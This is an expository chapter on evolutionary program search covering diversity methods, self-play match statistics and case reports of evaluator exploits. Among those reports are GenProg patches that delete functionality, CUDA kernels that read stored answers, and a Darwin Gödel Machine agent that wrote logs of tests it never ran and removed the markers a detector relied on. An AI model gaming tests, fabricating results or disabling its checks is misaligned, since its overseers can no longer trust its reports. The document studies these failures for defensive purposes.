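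*Age layers* give new programs time to improve before they compete with highly evolved ones. A program's age is the number of generations since its oldest ancestor entered the population as a random program, so an old program's children do not count as new. Each layer covers a range of ages, and programs compete only within their layer, moving to the next one as they get older. The search regularly refills the youngest layer with random programs. With five layers of equal size, a fifth of the evaluations go to the youngest, even when an older layer is close to a solution.

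*Fitness sharing* lowers a program's score according to how many similar programs there are. Suppose 90 programs of one kind score 10 each and 10 of another kind score 6 each. Dividing each score by the size of its group gives 0.11 and 0.6, so the rarer kind has the advantage. If selection is proportional to the shared score, the groups settle at about 62 and 38 programs. The search therefore continues to use over a third of its evaluations on the lower-scoring kind. Fitness sharing also requires measuring the similarity between programs, and a population of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs.

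*Lexicase selection* replaces the total score with results on individual tests. To choose a parent, it puts the tests in random order and keeps only the programs that did best on the first test. It then keeps the best among those left on the second test, and continues until one program is left or the tests run out.

Suppose that in a population of 100 programs, 99 pass only the first three of four tests, and one passes only the fourth. A two-way tournament selects that one program only if it draws it twice, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Lexicase selects it whenever the fourth test comes first, which happens a quarter of the time. This preserves a partial solution that could be useful in combination with the others, but also a program that passed by luck. Lexicase needs every program's result on every test, so unlike racing, it cannot save runs by dropping weak programs early. When results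 are exact error values, a single program usually wins on the first test and the remaining tests have no influence, so a common variant treats nearly equal errors as ties.

*Novelty search* ignores scores and chooses parents whose behaviour is unlike anything in the population or in an archive of earlier behaviours. This can help in the four-bit trap, where a hill climber gets stuck at 0000. Let a string's behaviour be its number of 1s. A search that changes one random bit at a time, and always continues from the string that most recently reached a new count, gets from 0000 to 1111 in about eight variants on average.

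That speed depends on defining behaviour well. If every different string counted as a different behaviour, novelty would not guide the search, which would have to try all 16. Programs can also be new in endless useless ways, and a search that rewards only novelty may spend most of its time on them.

*MAP-Elites* combines novelty with the score. It divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best program found in each, so a weak program survives until a better one is found for its cell. It draws parents at random from the programs it has kept. Some coding agents that rewrite their own code also keep an archive of earlier versions.

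Calculations for a 20-bit version of the trap, where the cells are again the numbers of 1s and each variant changes one random bit, show that MAP-Elites needs about 1,100 variants on average to get from a string of zeros to the best string. Random guessing needs about a million. If the score is just the number of 1s, there is no trap, and a hill climber needs only about 72 variants. MAP-Elites still needs about 1,100, because it keeps drawing parents from all the cells it has filled. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of features, and six features with ten intervals each produce a million cells.

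## Match records: original and modified versions playing each other

The experiments above scored every program on a fixed task, so scores from generation 10 and generation 1,000 were directly comparable. A game-playing program is usually scored by playing against another program, often an earlier version of itself. Such an opponent needs no separate design and gets stronger as the search goes on. But a long series of wins over earlier versions does not necessarily mean that the program has improved overall.

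### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of 16 features, such as control of the centre, plus a fixed term for the pieces on the board. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes how the program learned by playing itself. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed:

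```
after each game:
    if Alpha won or was ahead:
        copy Alpha's scoring formula to Beta
    if Beta won or was ahead:
        give Alpha a black mark
        if Alpha has three black marks:
            set Alpha's largest weight to 0
```

This is hill climbing with Beta as the incumbent and Alpha as the challenger, except that Alpha's changes moved the score of a position closer to the score the program got by looking further ahead, rather than being random. The black-mark rule was a way to escape local optima.

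In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It won three of the first seven, when its play was extremely poor, and only two of the last seven, when the program began to qualify as "a better-than-average player". The match record measured Alpha's lead over Beta, so it was a poor guide to how well either played. Samuel expected Alpha to win less often as learning went on, because a better Beta is harder to beat.

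Samuel also worried that Beta might copy Alpha after Alpha won by luck, so he later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. This record cannot be attributed to the new rule, because Samuel had changed several other things and a programming error had stopped the copying for part of the series.

### Hill climbing at backgammon

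In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair changed their player purely at random. The player was a neural network with 3,980 weights that scored the position after each legal move and chose the move with the highest score. They started with a champion whose weights were all zero, added random noise to its weights to make a challenger, and played the two against each other.

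At first a challenger replaced the champion if it won more than half of the games. Play improved quickly and then sank into mediocrity, because lucky novices kept replacing good champions. Pollack and Blair therefore had the networks play games in pairs, using the same dice but reversing the order of play. A challenger now had to win three games out of four, and even then the champion moved only a small step towards it:

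```
champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger
```

If the four games were independent, an equally good challenger would win at least three of them 31% of the time, and one that wins only 45% of its games would do so 24% of the time. The small step limits the damage from each of these mistakes.

The champion still got worse at times, so Pollack and Blair raised the requirement to five wins out of six after 10,000 generations and to seven out of eight after 70,000. After 100,000 generations the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program trained on human experts' preferences. Their best network won about 45%.

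The same schedule failed in nine of ten further runs, apparently because it became strict before challengers were winning often enough. In another set of runs, the search raised the requirement only after the challengers' success rate had passed 15%, and all ten players were competitive. As in Hu and Tang's experiments with language models, a stricter acceptance rule could leave the search with a worse program.

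Pollack and Blair believed they had nearly matched a network Gerald Tesauro trained in 1992. That network also learned by playing itself, but it used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated chance of winning from each position towards the estimate made later in the game. They concluded that self-play and the nature of backgammon mattered more to Tesauro's success than the learning method.

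Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by testing the 1992 networks against Pubeval. The network most like the one in the paper he was answering won 55.7% of 10,000 games. He compared the gap between those two networks to the gap between an average human player and a world-class one. When he replicated the hill climbing, it reached a 41% win rate and stopped while the weights were still so small that the network computed little more than a weighted sum of its inputs.

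The reply refutes the claim of near parity, which was the strongest argument that the learning method was unimportant. It also confirms the more surprising result that random mutation and very short matches can turn a network whose weights all start at zero into a reasonable player.

### The Elo scale and AlphaGo Zero's gate

Chess programmers express the difference between two versions in Elo points, after the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for human players. If one player's rating is D points higher, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

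```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400))
```

On the Elo scale, a lead of 35 points corresponds to an expected score of 55%, 100 points to 64% and 400 points to 91%. The scale treats strength as a single number, so leads add up. If A scores 60% against B and B scores 60% against C, each lead is 70 points, so A leads C by 140 points and should score 69% against it.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, trained a neural network on games that its best version so far had played against itself. At regular intervals, the newest network played 400 games against that best version and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them, a margin of about 35 Elo.

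| True share of games won by the new network | Chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

The gate therefore stopped nearly all useless changes and most small improvements. Ordinary hill climbing would lose those improvements, but in AlphaGo Zero a network that failed the gate went on training, so small gains could accumulate until it passed.

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, had no gate and always generated games with its latest network. It won about 60% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero. The gate was evidently not essential, but the two systems also differed in other ways, so the result does not show whether the gate had helped.

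### Stockfish's public tests

The open-source chess engine Stockfish has the largest public record of such matches. Developers submit changes to a system called Fishtest, and volunteers' computers play the changed program against the current one. For version 15, released in 2022, developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, about 1.5%. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year.

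According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change normally has to pass two tests, the first with about 10 seconds per player per game and the second with 60 seconds. Both are sequential probability ratio tests, which stop once the evidence is strong enough. Human reviewers can still reject a change that passes, and a complex change needs a large benefit. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that the testing system scores games in pairs, as Pollack and Blair did, and sets its thresholds in *normalised Elo*, which divides a lead by the typical variation in results.

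| Test | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, short games | 0 | 2 |
| Improvement, long games | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simplification, short or long games | −1.75 | 0.25 |

The test is set up so that a change whose true effect equals the lower threshold passes about 5% of the time, and one at the upper threshold passes about 95% of the time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) reports a change that passed a test with thresholds of 0 and 2 after 78,172 games. In that match, 2 normalised points were worth only about 0.85 ordinary Elo, or a score of 50.12%. In such a test, a change whose true effect equals either threshold needs about 160,000 games on average. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* suggests thresholds of 0 and 10 for most weaker engines, where larger gains are still possible.

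A useless change passes the short test 5% of the time and the long one about 1.2% of the time, so roughly 1 in 1,700 passes both. At today's thresholds, 13,000 useless changes would produce about eight false acceptances. Retrying an idea gives it more chances to pass by luck, so Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* advises developers to stop after four or five tries.

The thresholds for simplifications help limit bloat, because a change that simplifies the code without affecting the program's strength passes both tests about 80% of the time. The project also uses these thresholds for bug fixes and some other special cases. They can let through changes that make the program slightly weaker. One change accepted in August 2026 won 65,927 long games and lost 65,943, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026).

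The project tracks its overall progress by playing the current program against a fixed earlier release. The gain in these matches is usually less than the sum of the gains estimated for the individual changes, partly because of the winner's curse and partly because the search adapts to the opening positions used in its tests. A change may do less well from other openings.

Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 46 Elo for version 18 over version 17. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), the same gain is only 10 to 31 points, depending on the time limit. Differences in openings, opponents and hardware could explain the gap. Version 18 is also 268 to 470 points above version 9, released eight years earlier, in the index, which would be hard to explain if new versions had been beating their predecessors without getting stronger overall.

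### Winning every match without improving

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each winning 60% of the games. If C is the champion, B can replace it, A can replace B, and C can then replace A. Each challenger would pass AlphaGo Zero's gate 98% of the time, and would pass a longer match even more reliably, because it really is stronger than the champion it plays. After 30 replacements, the leads add up to about 2,100 Elo, but the champion is C again. Minsky's condition for progress rules out this case.

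Such cycles occur in practice. Pollack and Blair took every 5,000th champion from their backgammon run and had them play 1,000 games against one another. The champion from generation 45,000 beat the one from 70,000, which beat the one from 85,000, which beat the one from 45,000. Later champions still did much better than early ones against Pubeval, so the run had made progress.

The players a search produces can also get worse while still winning their matches. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, distinguished a player's apparent performance from its performance on an external measure, using games simple enough that each player's true quality is known. In one game, a player is a pair of numbers, and higher is better for both. When two players meet, the game compares them only on the number on which they differ less.

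| Champion | Sum | Why it beats the previous champion |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | 9 | starting champion |
| (1, 6) | 7 | closer on the second number, and 6 beats 5 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | closer on the first number, and 2 beats 1 |

After two wins, the new champion is worse than the original on both numbers, so the original would beat it and complete a cycle. A player such as (7, 7) would beat all three, so improvement is possible, but match results do not distinguish it from the changes that lead in a circle.

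How often cycles occur depends on the game. Chess engines of very different strength seldom form them, but they are more likely in a game with several specialised strategies that each defeat another. Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle. A tournament among A, B and C would give them equal ratings, since each scores 60% against one opponent and 40% against the other.

### Disengagement and forgetting

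Opponents that adapt can help a search find better programs. In 1990 W. Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. The shortest known network for 16 numbers had 60 comparisons. Hillis's search found one with 65 using ordinary tests, and one with 61 when the test inputs also evolved. Inputs scored well if networks sorted them wrongly. Once most networks could handle one kind of input, the inputs shifted to another, so the networks could not settle at a local optimum.

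Peter Angeline and Jordan Pollack found a similar benefit in tic-tac-toe a few years later. They evolved some programs against fixed expert players and others in knock-out tournaments within the population, and the tournaments produced more robust players. A knock-out tournament among 256 programs also takes only 255 matches, whereas playing every pair takes 32,640.

This benefit disappears if one side becomes too strong. If the test inputs defeat every network, all the networks score zero and all the inputs have the same perfect score, so selection within both groups is random. This failure is called *disengagement*. Watson and Pollack showed it with two populations of bit strings, in which the string with more 1s wins. Once every string in one population beat every string in the other, both populations drifted. If 90 of a string's 100 bits are 1s, a random flip removes a 1 nine times out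 of ten, so both populations lost 1s until their scores overlapped again.

Pollack and Blair measured a milder form of the problem by training backgammon networks against fixed opponents. A network facing a weak opponent learned quickly at first, then slowed once it was winning most games. One facing a strong opponent learned very slowly until it began to win. A network that always played its own current champion did better than either, because its chance of winning stayed near 50%.

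Matches do not always provide useful information. If draws are possible and a challenger must win to replace the champion, a champion that can force a draw keeps its place however badly it plays otherwise. Pollack and Blair call such outcomes "mediocre stable states" and suggest that backgammon avoids them because it has no draws and the dice keep leading to unfamiliar positions.

*Forgetting* happens when an opponent's strategy disappears from the search. Mutations can then damage the code that counters it without being rejected, because that code no longer affects the score. If the strategy returns later, it wins again, and the search has to rediscover the defence. The match record would show a series of improvements even though the programs had regained a defence they had lost.

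### Keeping earlier opponents

The most direct remedy is to keep old champions as opponents. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew tested this method, called a *hall of fame*, on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe in 1997. They saved the best program of each generation and tested new programs against both current opponents and a sample of the saved ones.

Against a hall that contains A, B and C from the 60% cycle, each of the three scores 50% on average, so there is no reason to replace one with another. A program that wins 55% of its games against all three would score higher than any of them. In the game with pairs of numbers, (2, 4) would beat (1, 6) but lose to (4, 5), so an acceptance rule that required it to beat both would reject it. The hall also keeps selection favouring programs whose old defences still work, but it cannot expose a weakness that no earlier champion exploited.

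Rosin and Belew also used a form of fitness sharing, which divides the credit for beating an opponent among all the programs that beat it. A program earns a full point for beating one opponent that no other program beats, but only 0.3 points in total for beating three opponents that each lose to nine other programs as well.

In DeepMind's *league* for the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, published in 2019, the main players spent about half of their matches on past players, more often those that were hard to beat, and about a third on current versions of the main players. The rest were against old opponents they could no longer beat and programs trained to find their weaknesses. Those programs can expose weaknesses that a hall of fame misses because no past champion exploited them.

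These remedies require more computation. They also make the search adapt more slowly to an opponent with a new winning strategy, because a champion added to a hall of fame of 100 accounts for only about 1% of the score if all count equally. Since all these opponents come from the same search, measuring progress still requires opponents from outside it.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to programs written by a language model. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a 1984 game in which they run in one shared memory of 8,000 cells. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its opponents' code, and the last one running wins.

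Each search starts with a single warrior. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes and alters warriors, and MAP-Elites keeps the best one for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. The round's champion then becomes an opponent in later rounds. During a battle, the surviving warriors divide a fixed reward at every step, so a warrior earns more reward by lasting longer and by eliminating others.

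The method produced specialists when it ran for only one round against each of 294 human-written warriors separately. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96% of the human ones, but the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 28%.

In a longer experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran 96 searches over many rounds and tested the champions against 317 human warriors that had not been used to guide the searches. The share that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds, even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. When new warriors faced up to ten earlier champions instead of one, the number of three-way cycles among champions fell by 77%. Part of this drop may have come from champions changing less between rounds, since each new opponent has less influence in a longer list. Cycles and progress can therefore occur in the same search, as they did in backgammon.

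Preserving variety within a round also helped. When Kumar and colleagues replaced MAP-Elites with a version that kept only the best warrior, scores fell, especially in later rounds. Champions from separate searches gradually performed more alike against the human-written warriors, though their code remained as different as before. This convergence was weak and visible only in averages over many searches.

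One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human ones, but Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of strong play, so it is not typical. The gain in generality may also come from additional search as well as from changing opponents, because later rounds started from earlier champions. The experiment did not include a search with the same total budget against a fixed, varied set of human opponents, which would have shown how much the changing opponents contributed.

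## Case reports: winning programs that do not do the task

The champions in the match records played the game, even when they cycled without improving. Selection can also produce a degenerate solution, which scores well without doing the task. Most of the evidence comes from case reports, which show how this happens but not how often.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted, about evolved programs that had surprised them. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise is probably that experimenters selected for something other than what they intended, but this is their judgment and not a count.

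### Trivial outputs

GenProg repairs faulty programs by making random edits and scoring each variant by the tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it has no numbers out of order.

The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, a condition that a human programmer would take for granted. Similarly, another GenProg project limited processor time, and some of the resulting programs slept forever, which uses none.

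A program can also score well while ignoring its input. The curve-fitting population that settled on the constant 0.0769947 ignored its input, though its score was only a compromise. In an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, neural networks had to learn which items were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored the items. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every other item. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

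Correcting a score can open a new loophole. Peter Krčah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump, and first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures that had a heavy head on a long pole and swung their feet into the air by falling over.

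### Deleted functions

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined its patches and those of two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They called a patch *plausible* if it gave the right output on every test used to accept it, and *correct* if it removed the bug. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a branch to go one way, or making a function return early.

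| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 | |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 | |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 | |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 | |
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Bugs reported fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 | |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

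Kali did at least as well as the other systems on the last two counts. The "deletions" in the table include inserted statements that end a function or the whole program early. Qi and colleagues also found that 36 of the 105 bugs were deliberate changes to the program's behavior, leaving 69 actual bugs.

Nearly three quarters of GenProg's patches were not even plausible, but GenProg accepted them because of faults in the evaluator. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, so GenProg accepted 137 wrong patches. The test script for PHP was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a bad patch could crash the script that was testing it. The evaluator counted some of these crashes as passes.

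The plausible but incorrect patches had a different cause. Often only one test exercised the faulty feature, so deleting the feature made that test pass without making any other test fail. One libtiff bug was a safety check that rejected valid input. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the evaluator, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, GenProg produced no patches.

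They suggest two reasons. The edits GenProg could make may not have included a correct repair for most of these bugs. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed only one test. A variant either passed that test or scored no better than the original, which is the plateau that Minsky described.

A different group found the same result in Java rather than C. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reports that repair systems produced patches for 47 Java bugs. A manual check of 84 patches found correct fixes for nine of the bugs.

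### How GenProg's developers responded

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues including Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, confirmed much of the problem. The study used 998 faulty versions of six small programs written by students. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one for GenProg to use in the repair and one to measure the result. The median patch passed every test in the first set and 75% of those in the second. Repairs to programs that already passed most of their tests were more likely to break something than to improve them. But the students' own fixes also failed some of the independent tests, and the tools did no worse.

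Researchers nevertheless continued to count a bug as repaired when the patched program passed its tests. *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (Le Goues et al., December 2015) lists 90 of 185 bugs as repaired by GenProg. Le Goues et al. offered these results as a baseline for other researchers and did not examine them in detail.

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) accept that tests are only a partial specification, but argue that comparing each patch with the developer's fix is probably too strict, because a bug can be fixed in many ways. Their example is a GenProg patch that limits a server to 127 types of request tag. The official fix has no such limit, but the server has only 30 types, so the two behave identically in practice.

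They also argue that removing functionality can be acceptable. In their test on a web server, a patch closed a security hole but disabled one kind of text replacement. The share of PHP requests that received a different response was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Such a patch may be the best option when an attack is under way and nobody is available to write a proper fix.

This defence works for some patches but does not restore the original count of 55. For each patch they classed as incorrect, Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed a fault, so they did not reject those patches merely for differing from the human fix. Deletions can also help a programmer find a bug or a gap in the tests. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a web program that passed with an empty response header because no test checked the header's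 contents.

### Taking credit and copying

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, used rules of thumb to discover new ideas and new rules. Each rule had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule helped discover something valuable. One new rule soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it searched for valuable ideas and added its own name to their lists of discoverers.

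In Eurisko, the rules being rewarded could edit the record used to assign credit. Lenat responded by putting some code where the rules could not change it. If a self-modifying agent can write to its own archive of scores, that archive needs the same protection.

Thomas Ray's Tierra, first run in 1990, did not score its programs. It started with an 80-instruction program that copied itself into a shared memory, with occasional errors. Programs that copied themselves faster became common. Soon 45-instruction parasites appeared that had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. They took less time to copy because they were shorter, so they spread as long as there were enough hosts.

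Ray wanted to study evolution, so the parasites were a success for him. Someone trying to breed efficient self-copying programs would have considered them failures, since a parasite cannot copy itself alone. Running each program in isolation would have shown this.

Copying can also be a degenerate solution when the task is to improve programs. Suppose a search scores program editors by the average performance of the agents they produce, starting from an agent that solves 40% of its tasks. One editor changes the agent, which raises its score by 5 points 20% of the time, lowers it by 10 points 40% of the time, and otherwise has no effect. Another returns the agent unchanged. The first editor's agents average 37%, so the editor that changes nothing scores higher.

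```
real editor, average:      40 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.4 × 10       = 37%
copying editor, average:   40%
real editor, best of five: 40 + 0.67 × 5 − 0.01 × 10     = 43%
```

Selection on the average score favours the copier. Langdon's long runs showed a similar preference for unchanged offspring. If each editor makes five attempts and the search scores only the best one, the real editor wins, because it has a 67% chance of at least one gain and only a 1% chance of five losses. A noisy test would also inflate the best-of-five score, an effect known as the winner's curse.

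### Faults in the evaluator

An exploit can spoil the scores of other programs too. In one GenProg experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every variant in the population a perfect score.

Robert Feldt's search for a way to stop aircraft on a carrier found seemingly perfect solutions almost at once. They applied so much force that the simulator couldn't store the value, which sometimes became zero, in which case the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

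In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups in CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Language models had written the kernels and a search had selected the fastest. Outside programmers soon found that some of the speed-ups were not real. The evaluator had left the correct answer in memory, where a kernel could read it instead of calculating it. Sakana acknowledged the fault and revised its evaluator.

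Mathematicians who used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve met a subtler version of this problem. If a checker tests a condition only at sample points, the search can find a construction that breaks the condition between them. A checker that allows a small rounding error can also accept a construction that meets the condition only because of the rounding. Exact arithmetic, or a check that always rounds against the candidate, prevents this.

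In a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent removed the markers used to detect fake tool calls. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the agent's language model sometimes wrote a log of tests it had never run, and later took the log as proof that its code worked. The developers started a separate run to correct this. In that run, the agent's code placed markers around the record of every real tool call. The score fell if the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, because this meant the model was imitating a tool call.

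The highest possible score was 2. One version reached 1.67 without exploiting the detector. Another reached 2 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. The edit replaced the markers with a more structured record, so it may not have been an attempt to defeat the detector, but selection would favour it either way.

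The developers found the exploit by reading the system's record of changes. They had hidden the detection code from the agent because exploits were more frequent when the agent could see it, but this evidently did not prevent all of them.

### Properties nobody scored

A search can also remove valuable behavior that the original program had but the tests didn't check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in controlled experiments in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, so they could measure how often it happened, though only under the conditions they set up.

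The starting programs were correct and checked for permission before every protected action. Language models then edited them to reduce the cost of these checks. Some edited programs stored the permission and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. These programs passed all the initial tests, which covered both safety and cost.

After four rounds, the experimenters introduced a new kind of permission that depended on a grant held elsewhere. Withdrawing that grant cancelled the permission without changing the token's version number. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 now carried out unauthorised actions. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often failed to do permitted work, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All the original programs also stayed correct because they still checked every time. The search had removed these extra checks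 because they cost money, and no test covered the change they protected against.

Another experiment added the new tests to searches with an archive, using software from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. It compared searches that kept using old scores with searches that rescored the archived programs.

| Selected program after 60 edits, 48 runs | Old scores kept | Scores refreshed |
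|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the main tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

In all 22 unsafe runs, the archive already contained a correct program, but the unsafe one won because it still had a high score from before the rules changed. The three unsafe programs in the last column show that re-scoring catches only the problems that the tests detect.

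Hill climbing also keeps the incumbent when every challenger fails, which is a problem if the incumbent fails too. Zhang and colleagues found 14 cases in which the incumbent and both challengers failed the safety tests, and the usual rule left an unsafe program running in all of them. Returning to the original program restored safety every time, but the original is a safe choice only if it still passes the current tests.

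The original was also a better starting point for repairs. For the same 42 failed programs, six rounds of editing the failed version left 14 unsafe, while editing the original left one unsafe. The difference varied between language models and was small for some. Searches that ran the full tests throughout still cut the programs' running costs by more than 43% on average, excluding the cost of the tests.

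The experimenters chose a change that would defeat an obvious shortcut, so 22 out of 24 is not an estimate for software in general. Their programs were also small, and the editing models did not change. But the mechanism does not depend on these choices. If a property takes resources to provide and the evaluator gives no credit for it, programs without it score higher.

### Why a stronger search finds more exploits

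Selection is based on the score, so points gained through a scoring error count as much as points earned through real ability. Unlike the winner's curse, this advantage doesn't disappear on re-testing. The empty-list repair would pass the same tests every time, so repeating them would only make the result look more certain.

Suppose one variant in 10,000 exploits a fault in the evaluator. A search that tries 100 variants has a 1% chance of finding such an exploit. With 10,000 variants the chance is 63%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%. If the exploit has the top score, selection can quickly fill the population with copies of it.

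Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured how many of the patches that pass the tests are wrong. They studied 69 real bugs, and their two systems' search spaces contained correct patches for 24 of them, usually no more than one per bug. For most of the programs, hundreds of wrong patches passed for every correct one, and sometimes a thousand did. With 300 wrong patches and one correct one, a search that stops at a random passing patch is right once in 301 attempts on average.

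When the systems were allowed more kinds of edit, their search spaces contained correct patches for more bugs. But the systems often found fewer correct patches, because they had more patches to test and more wrong ones passed the tests first. Searching a larger space therefore does not always give a better result, even when the tests are the same and chance does not affect the scores.

A search can make up for some of this by trying the variants most likely to be correct first. One of the two systems, Prophet, had learned from successful human patches which changes were likely to be right. In its standard form it could reach a correct patch for 19 bugs, and for 15 of those the first patch to pass was correct. A language model trained on human code may have a similar advantage over random edits. But it can also find ways to exploit an evaluator by analyzing its code, while random edits can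 exploit it only by accident.

### Testing the defences

More tests would have caught many of these cases. One extra condition rules out the empty list. Smith and colleagues found that patches generalised better when the tests used for the repair covered more of the program's behaviour. In Long and Rinard's study, PHP had at least ten times as many tests as any other program, and only tens of wrong patches passed for each correct one. But the number of tests matters little if the tests check the wrong thing, as libtiff's did.

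Hidden tests can expose a patch that works only on the tests used to select it, but not an exploit that works on the hidden tests too. For example, a kernel that reads the answer from memory will also pass hidden tests if the evaluator leaves their answers there. A better defence against such exploits is to run the program where it cannot reach the answers, the scoring code or the records of earlier scores.

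Programs can also evolve to behave differently under test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so the system tested each mutant separately and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by chance and replicated faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment.

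Human readers uncovered many of the cases here, but only when they were looking for the right thing. Qi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which programmers judged how easy GenProg's patches were to maintain. The patches did well, perhaps because short deletions are easy to read, and nothing in the study indicated that anyone had noticed they were wrong. Programs can also reduce the number of patches people have to read. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) describes a filter that removed 62 of 110 incorrect generated patches and none of the correct ones, though it rejected some correct patches written by people.

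When a task has a complete mathematical definition, an exact verifier ensures that the winning program does the task. For the sorting networks that Hillis evolved, which have 16 inputs, it is enough to test all 65,536 sequences of 0s and 1s, because a network that sorts all of these sorts everything. A proof checker does the same for a mathematical theorem, provided that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. An ordinary sorting program needs a proof that its output is in order and contains the same numbers as its input. Because a program that sleeps forever never gives a wrong answer, the proof must also show that the program finishes.

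Exact checking does not help when the definition leaves something out. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as earlier designs, but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. In another project, William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model to calculate the energy. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

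## Reports from working systems that use language models to write variants

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch search for better programs by having a language model edit existing ones. Their results include new mathematical constructions and faster code that companies now run. Anyone can check the constructions, but the developers or their customers reported most of the other results, and they choose what to publish.

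### Why a language model changes the search

A random edit to ordinary code usually stops it from running. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues argued that language models trained on code can make much better mutations. Their training data include successive changes to programs, so the models can approximate the changes a person would likely make. Using such a model with MAP-Elites, the researchers generated hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that design walking robots for a simulated world that was absent from the original model's training data.

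A model can also make several dependent changes in one edit, and AlphaEvolve's instructions tell it to keep them consistent.

Una-May O'Reilly, who compared hill climbing with populations in the 1990s, later helped to rebuild the operators of genetic programming as prompts (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024, *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*). Someone still has to write the prompts, but no longer has to define every permitted change in advance.

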